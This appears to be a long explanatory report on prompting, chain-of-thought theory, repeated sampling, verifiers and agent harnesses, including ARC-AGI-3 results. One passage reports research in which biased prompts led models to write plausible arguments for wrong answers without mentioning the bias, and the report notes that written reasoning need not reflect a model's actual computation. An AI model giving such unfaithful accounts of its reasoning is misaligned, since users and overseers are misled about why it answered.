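Other findings on politeness are inconsistent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which the best level of politeness varied by language, and another in which rude prompts did slightly better than polite ones with GPT-4o. The survey concludes that tone has no stable relationship with performance.

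*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compared an expert-role prompt with two simpler ones on eight reasoning models, using 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The expert prompt cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options. GPT-5 scored 98.6% with that prompt, 98.8% with one that just asked for the answer, and 98.6% with one that demanded a single letter. No model showed a significant overall difference between prompts. GPT-5 had almost no room to improve, but the expert prompt also did not significantly help the two weakest models, which scored around 60%. Because that prompt combined a role with a method, the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also weak evidence about writing style, where a role may matter more.

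Ku's results show how a prompting trick can look effective in a small test but not in a larger one. On 77 questions from a newer exam, one of the weak models scored 53.2% with the plain prompt and 70.1% when told to give only a letter. The difference among the three prompts was statistically significant. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the same two prompts scored 63.2% and 62.7%.

### Rules that stop helping

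A prompt can also become less useful when a new model is released. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, calls one such change the "Prompting Inversion". The experiment compared three prompts on GSM8K, using three OpenAI models. The first contained only the problem. The second also asked the model to think step by step, an instruction that has itself been getting less useful. The third told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show its arithmetic, and forbade it to use outside common sense or any numbers not in the problem.

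| Model | Problems | Problem only | Step by step | Detailed rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

According to Khan, the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-4o deducted the absent guests twice with the step-by-step prompt but got the answer right with the rules. GPT-5 normally applied a 25% discount followed by "an additional 10% off the sale price" correctly, but under the rules it stopped after the first discount, on the grounds that the problem did not state the sale price as a number.

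The evidence for the inversion is stronger on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, the rules beat the step-by-step prompt by only four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. The scoring may also have favoured the rules, because they made the model mark its final answer, while the scoring program often had to take the last number in an unmarked reply. On GPT-5, the rules led to 31 more errors than the step-by-step prompt over the full benchmark, a gap that is unlikely to be chance, though they did no worse than giving no instructions. The explanation for their failure rests on three errors in the 100-problem sample, and in another of the paper's examples the reasoning doesn't match the reported answer.

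### Prompting as behavioural science

Experiments with prompts may reveal little of general interest if the best wording changes from model to model. Holtzman and Tan nevertheless argue that these experiments are a form of behavioural science. Training produces a language model's behaviour without anyone designing it in detail, so researchers can study the model as they would an unfamiliar organism, by varying its input and observing how it responds. They distinguish this "prompt science", which has to make claims that an experiment could refute, from "prompt engineering", the search for whatever text gives the best score on a particular task.

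One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In earlier work, GPT-4 could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. It also did far better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the web, than with others. Prompting alone thus provided evidence on the first limit, since the skill depended on how familiar the task was from training.

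Holtzman and Tan see sensitivity to wording as useful to researchers. When a prompt gives little information, a model must infer a lot from small cues, and changing the cues shows which ones affect it. They acknowledge the objection that findings don't carry over to new models, but argue that the broad methods do, including putting examples in the prompt and having the model write out its reasoning. Testing a finding on several models helps separate general properties from the quirks of a single model.

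The evidence supports this reply more for kinds of change than for particular prompts. Lu and colleagues found that an order's score on one size of GPT-3 was almost unrelated to its score on another. But Thakur and colleagues found that their eight models largely agreed on which types of rewording hurt performance most, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The label biases also offer a general explanation for why an order fails, even though its effect does not carry over from one model to another.

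Critics also compare searching for a good prompt to trying many statistical analyses and publishing the one that worked. Holtzman and Tan respond that a model can't be tested without a prompt, so every test measures the model, prompt and sampling method together. That justifies using the best available prompt, but not choosing it on the questions used for the final score. Because Khan's rules didn't help on GPT-5, a claim that a certain kind of instruction helps needs to be retested on each new model.

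## More computation at answer time: written reasoning and repeated attempts

The instruction to think step by step, one of the prompts in Khan's comparison, adds computation by making the output longer, since the model runs through all its layers again for each extra token. Asking for several answers to the same question also adds computation. Both methods test the second limit, that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token.

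### The depth of a single pass

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, every position combines its own information with information from earlier positions. A longer prompt adds positions and therefore computation, but the model processes the positions in parallel. The number of sequential steps depends only on the number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a circuit that becomes wider with a longer input but never deeper. To gain depth, the model has to write a token and read it back as part of its input.

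Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each line of a list is an instruction to swap the cups in two places. The first line swaps places 1 and 2, which turns ABCDE into BACDE. The second swaps places 2 and 5, giving BECDA, and the third swaps places 1 and 3, giving CEBDA. The task is to give the order after the last line.

A person who follows a list of a thousand swaps one at a time needs a thousand steps. A team could work faster by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, all pairs at the same time, and then combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap doesn't need this method. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap,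 so each pass needs little computation.

### What written steps make possible

Complexity theory groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. TC0, a class inside P, contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

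A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that may use majority gates. The result assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers stored with about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small, constant-depth circuit and joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth. It uses majority gates because attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, averages many numbers.

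Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the power of a transformer that writes intermediate tokens depends on how many it writes. With later refinements from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, the results are:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of *n* tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
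| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | All "regular" problems, and nothing that takes more than about *n*² time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

A regular problem is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking the order of five cups is an example, since they have only 120 possible orders.

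The proof covers all of P by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine. The transformer finds the symbol the machine is now reading by adding up the recorded movements to get the current position on the tape, then looking up what the machine wrote when it was last there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a transformer for polynomially many tokens in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve anything outside P with that many tokens.

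Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. They proved that a transformer of constant depth that writes *T* steps can solve any problem a circuit with *T* gates can. The transformer needs only a constant number of bits per number, but its vectors must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations (the general form of the cups problem), especially in transformers with few layers.

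These theorems show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training will find them. The single-pass limit applies as inputs grow without bound, so it doesn't give the length at which a given model fails. A network with 96 layers in principle has enough depth for the 20 rounds that a million swaps require. If GPT-3 fails at 50 swaps, the cause is more likely what it learned than its depth.

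He and colleagues tested where trained models fail by training small transformers, most with four layers, to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were right at every length. Without written steps, accuracy fell to chance as the lists got longer, though models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. Models that wrote fewer intermediate results than there were rearrangements didn't solve the task.

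### What is proved, and what the 2026 results changed

Researchers have proved that a single pass is limited to TC0 and that polynomially many written tokens reach all of P. The conclusion that writing adds power also depends on P being larger than TC0, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question. If the classes were equal, a constant-depth circuit could do any polynomial-time computation, but it might have to be enormous, and training might never find it.

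The argument about the cups problem depends on the more specific assumption that constant-depth circuits with majority gates (TC0) can't solve every problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with log *n*. Researchers generally believe this but haven't proved it. The team's method of combining swaps in pairs shows that the cups problem is in NC1. The problem is also one of the hardest in that class, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. TC0 circuits can solve the version with four cups or fewer.

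Written steps provably extend what transformers can solve when they use a constant number of bits per number. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates and is provably smaller. One problem outside AC0 is finding the final order of two cups from a list in which each line either swaps them or leaves them alone. The answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd, which no AC0 circuit family can determine for lists of every length but which is easy to work out with written steps.

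The assumptions behind these results still hold, although several other beliefs about hard problems were overturned in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and now lack that support, though their conclusions may still be true. The theorems above don't use the hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't prove that a polynomial number of written steps is enough to solve 3-SAT.

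In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a polynomial closely related to the determinant. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the year's most important result in the field to that point, but adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

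Progress on ordinary circuits has been much smaller. Separating TC0 from P requires showing that some problem in P needs constant-depth circuits larger than any polynomial. At the start of November, the best lower bound for any function in P on circuits of unrestricted depth was about 3.5*n* gates, according to Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) has since reported a bound slightly above linear, *N*(log *N*)^η for some small positive η. This bound can't separate the classes because it concerns a problem in AC0, and constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve every such problem by definition.

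Experts disagree about how soon the larger questions will be answered. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Such a proof would not by itself settle whether TC0 equals P.

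### From worked solutions to models that reason unasked

People were using written reasoning before these theorems existed. Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the solution to each before its answer. On the GSM8K word problems, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the written solutions. The previous record was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a separate model to check its answers. The method did not help small models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

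Three control experiments with another Google model, LaMDA, tested possible explanations for the gain. Worked solutions in the examples raised its score on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so merely cueing relevant knowledge was not enough. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave 6.4%, so extra tokens without useful content didn't help either. Examples with only an equation instead of written reasoning gave 5.4%.

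Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The wording mattered, since accuracy on MultiArith was only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Similar cues can also get base models to write out their reasoning.

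The contrast between arithmetic and everyday knowledge holds generally. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, analysed results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it. Even on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

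This is roughly what the theory predicts. A long calculation requires a chain of dependent steps, unlike recalling a capital city. But the match is loose, because most exam questions are short and nobody knows how much depth they require. Some of the benefit may come from imitating careful solutions in the training text, where a correct answer is more likely to follow a correct derivation. That would address the third limit as much as the second.

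By 2025, asking a model to think step by step helped much less than it once had. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke and colleagues at Wharton again used the GPQA Diamond science questions, asking each one 25 times per prompt. Among models not specifically trained to reason, asking for step-by-step thinking instead of a direct answer raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 4.4-point gain for GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant. It also made answers more variable, so models sometimes got questions wrong that they reliably got right when answering directly.

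Reasoning models gained very little from being told to reason, which they already do by default. OpenAI's o3-mini improved by 2.9 points and o4-mini by 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3 points worse. Responses took 20–80% longer. The instruction has become less valuable, but the study gives no reason to think that reasoning has become less useful.

### When the score depends on the chain

Written reasoning can raise a score without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The theorems require only that tokens carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, and those tokens don't have to be readable or reflect the model's computation faithfully.

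He and colleagues tested this dependence by altering finished chains before the model gave its answer. They proved that if the replacement ignores what the chain contained, accuracy can't exceed what a shallow circuit could achieve on the task. This applies to filler tokens and to a repeat of the question, however the model was trained. If NC1 is not inside TC0, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess on rearrangements of five objects. Their small trained models fell to guessing when the chain was erased.

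Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 points on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. When the models had only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The models evidently read their answers from the chain.

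The loss doesn't show how many of these problems need serial computation, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on them. A model trained to reason first may also be bad at answering directly, even when a single pass would be enough.

Filler or pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from reasoning in earlier work cited by He and colleagues. This is compatible with the theorem because extra positions make the computation wider, and a wide, shallow computation is enough for some tasks.

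A chain of thought can also lower a score by supporting a wrong answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased prompts, for example by reordering the options in the examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options and rarely mentioned the bias.

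### Several attempts at one question

Because a model samples its tokens, it can answer the same question differently each time. The simplest way to use more computation is to let it try again. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

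Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it. Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are right. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p* gives a result that is too low on average when *k* is greater than 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimator without this bias:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

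The fraction is the share of groups of *k* attempts, drawn from the *n*, that contain no right answer. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83.2%. Testers need at least *k* attempts per problem, and they average the estimates over all problems. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem.

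Their results also show the difference between producing a correct answer and selecting it. Codex-S, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of 100 attempts passed all the tests. When the researchers picked one attempt per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%. For another third of the problems, the model had written a working program, but this method didn't select it. This is the third limit again, since the most likely text was often not the correct text.

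Repeated attempts alone do little to overcome the second limit. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit. A vote among five immediate answers therefore stays within TC0, as each answer does. The attempts gain depth only if the model writes out steps within them, or if later attempts build on earlier ones.

### Voting, searching and checking

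The simplest method of selection is a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question with five independent attempts, the vote is right when at least three attempts are right, which has the probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that a vote of five is right | Chance that at least one of five is right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

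A vote strengthens whichever answer the model already tends to give. With 101 attempts, the vote would be right about 98% of the time in the first row and 2% in the second. The 92% in the second row is worth little by itself, because the difficulty is in choosing the right answer from among the attempts. Anyone can be sure of including the right answer to a yes-or-no question by writing down both "yes" and "no".

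Votes work better when there are many possible wrong answers. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over dozens of different numbers, the right one will usually get the most votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each problem and took the most common final answer. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

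Voting also helps only if the attempts differ. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case voting helps. But it might instead always answer the same 60% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest, in which case voting changes nothing.

Tree search selects among partial solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 hard puzzles where the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. At each step the model proposed several ways to combine two of the remaining numbers, rated whether 24 was still within reach, and kept the five most promising. This solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 9% for a vote among 100 chains.

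At least one of the 100 chains was right for 49% of the puzzles. A program that checked the arithmetic could have found the correct chain, so better selection would have raised the score from 9% to 49%. The tree did better still because it also improved the search. About 60% of the ordinary chains went wrong in their first step, and the tree could abandon a bad first step and continue from a better one.

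A trained checker can choose among the answers instead of a vote. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether a solution was correct. They generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one it rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model used this way did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the checker rated highly.

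A fallible checker limits the gains from repeated attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers would be right, and making more attempts would not change that proportion.

Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found this kind of ceiling in *Large Language Monkeys*. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama 3 models produced at least one right answer to over 95% of the problems in two sets of mathematics questions, but selecting an answer by majority vote or with a learned checker stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Extra attempts were much more useful on programming tasks with automatic tests, where an open model resolved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt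 and 56% with 250.

Selection is therefore the bottleneck wherever a model can produce a right answer but nothing can reliably identify it. Software tests and proof checkers ease this problem for code and mathematics. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, for example, came with a verification in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Essays and medical judgments have no equivalent check. The gap between pass@1 and pass@*k* also matters in the debate about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

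### What more computation cannot supply

For some problems, selecting a correct answer is easy but finding one is hard. Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. A program only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. A model that samples groups at random would almost certainly never find one.

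The less likely each attempt is to succeed, the more attempts a model needs. For an even chance of at least one success, it needs about 69 attempts if each has a 1% chance of succeeding, and about 6,900 if each has a 0.01% chance. Repeated attempts don't help if the model never produces the necessary idea, but longer reasoning still can if it breaks the problem into steps that the model is likely enough to produce.

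Written steps have their own limits. A model that writes a polynomial number of them can't solve problems outside P, such as playing perfect chess on boards of any size, which provably takes exponential time. Real models also have a finite context, and an early mistake in a chain can make all the later steps wrong.

Extra computation also can't supply missing information. A model can work out the consequences of the facts in its weights and prompt, but if neither contains the result of yesterday's election, a longer chain of reasoning or a vote over more attempts will only produce a better-argued guess. The guess may look more trustworthy, because attempts that share the same outdated facts tend to agree.

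## Memory, tools and the software around the model

When a model lacks a fact, a program can search for it and add the result to the context. Such a program is part of a harness, the software around a model that builds its context, keeps its memory, runs its tools and calls it repeatedly. The harness assembles a new prompt for every call, and most of that prompt may be text that the model or its tools produced earlier.

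### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks a model to find out why a calendar program prints the wrong date. The harness builds the first context from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It then calls the model, which writes that the tests might narrow down the fault and gives a command to run them. The model only produces text, so the harness runs the command, adds the command and its output to the history, and calls the model again. If the output names a file, the model may write a command to read it, then one to change a line, then one to run the tests again. The loop ends when the model answers without giving a command or when the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost.

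ReAct, published in 2022 by researchers at Princeton and Google, is an early version of this loop. The model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The reasoning helps it choose an action, and the result of the action can correct the reasoning. Without actions, the model might guess what the file contains and base ten more steps on the guess. The loop also helps with the second limit, fixed computation per token, because each call can build on the results of earlier ones.

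The weights don't change between calls, so the model has access to its earlier steps only if the harness supplies them again. If the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each step adds another 2,000, the fiftieth call has 100,000, and all fifty calls total 2.55 million. A long task becomes expensive and may exceed the context window, so the harness has to shorten the history.

Truncation deletes the oldest messages, which may include the observation that explained the fault. Compaction replaces the history with a condensed version, often a summary that the model writes. A summary can preserve the main findings of hundreds of messages but leave out a detail that matters later. The model can also write notes as it works, such as "the error appears only in leap years", and the harness can store them in a file for later calls.

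### Selecting from more text than the context holds

Retrieval adds only the passages that seem relevant to the current step to the context. In a common design, a program splits documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each one into a vector, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. It also turns the question into a vector, then inserts the passages whose vectors are closest to it. If the search misses the right passage, retrieval doesn't help the model answer.

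A model can also search the record of its own work. The Read-Grep-Bash Agent, by Fox, Wang and colleagues, uses text search and Python scripts on the logs of games it is playing. With a full log, the model doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter, as it would when writing a summary. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this approach won first place in the paper track of that year's ARC Prize, a competition on reasoning puzzles.

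Some questions concern a whole text that is too long for a model to read at once. Recursive language models, which researchers at MIT proposed in 2025, keep the text outside the context as data that the model can examine by writing code. To find out which of 600 contracts allow early termination, the model might write a loop that gives each contract to a separate call of the same model and collects the answers. At a 1% error rate, about six of the 600 answers would still be wrong. Splitting the text also works less well when the answer depends on comparing distant parts.

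### Games without instructions

The clearest evidence of how much a harness can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that the games would require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

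The 25 public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games (the "semi-private" set) to test companies' models and the other half for its competition.

The score rewards efficiency. If a typical successful human needed *h* actions to finish a level and the model needed *a*, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that uses five times as many earns 4%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or that it was more efficient but left some levels unfinished.

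Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. That is why it says humans can solve all of the games. A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set.

### What the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter keep

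Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before each move. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over the model's visible reply to the next move but not this reasoning, so the model keeps only the notes it wrote in the reply. The Provider Adapter instead uses the model provider's service to preserve the hidden reasoning between calls, and it compacts long histories. ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning "opaque" because testers cannot read it.

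OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the semi-private games to find out why it had scored only 7.8%. In the official harness, the model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only 42 frames.

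Retaining the reasoning and replacing truncation with compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. But OpenAI was testing its own model on the easier games and did not publish a separate score for each setting.

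In September, ARC Prize compared the two harnesses itself on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for OpenAI's new model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

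The best result with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best result with the Standard harness. More reasoning per move made the Standard runs cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Raising effort from medium to maximum also increased the Standard score by 24 points, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the rules again at each move, and more effort helps it do so.

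Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. Constantin points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The gap was still very large within the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

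After the launch, OpenAI revised five of the metrics it had published with Astra, according to Constantin. The ARC-AGI-3 result has held up. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November, still lists 99.95% for the GPT-6 family.

The gap between the two harnesses remained in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, so the effect is not specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

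### Added ability or withheld memory

The title of Constantin's article credits the harness with Astra's score. On this reading, the adapter adds an ability, because the system that scored 99.9% included a store of past reasoning and a compaction method as well as the model. But the Standard harness allows notes, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better with it than either version of Astra. So a model that does badly with the Standard harness may have a real weakness in deciding what to write down.

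OpenAI thinks the plain setup removed earlier reasoning that the model can normally see. It trains its models with that reasoning still in the conversation, and does the same in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding software. The two settings also contain no information about the games. They carry only the model's own observations, actions and conclusions from move to move.

A model's failures may come partly from its harness settings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the two models, which both scored below 1%. In some, a model noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into a general rule, or finished a level without learning anything it could use in the next. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and found that much of it came from the harness settings. Harness settings may also have caused some of the failures in the earlier replays,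 although OpenAI's experiment did not include those models.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user can turn them on. He acknowledged that providers with different settings may not be tested on equal terms, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear. His position in July was more permissive than the policy in *ARC-AGI-3*, which excluded harnesses from official scores.

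The evidence favours the second reading for the Provider Adapter. An arrangement that only returns a model's own reasoning cannot supply the rules of a game, so Astra must have worked them out. At medium effort, the elicitation gap in the Standard harness was therefore at least 59.8 points. The Standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model can work from notes it has chosen to keep, but it's misleading as a measure of how well the model can learn a game under normal conditions.

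### Harnesses that people built for the games

A harness can also contain knowledge that its designers put there. ARC Prize illustrated this with a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a model inside it would contribute nothing to the score.

In early tests, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without one. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unseen games. Two games are limited support for such a broad conclusion, but they show that a harness can be very effective on one game and useless on another.

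Later harnesses did much better on the public set. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that AVO, its agent system, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5 and finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips. The system stores earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. For the games, AVO gave the model each frame as text, without describing the rules.

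NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from a 30% baseline but warns that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution. The baseline score, 30.16%, comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and was measured on the harder semi-private games with a different reasoning setting. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% with the same model and its own harness, and compared it with the same baseline.

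GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer comparison, because three of its results come from the public games. It scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and about 99% in one of the harnesses that *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested. The last increase suggests that tools can add a great deal beyond the memory of past reasoning. Rodionov's agents ran in Codex and could write files and run Python, so they could calculate a plan or simulate a move without using an action in the game.

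Rodionov compared four versions of the harness to find out which features mattered:

- The textual version had the model describe the game's rules in words.
- The executable version also required a program that simulated the game.
- The simplification version added prompts to replace special cases in that program with general rules.
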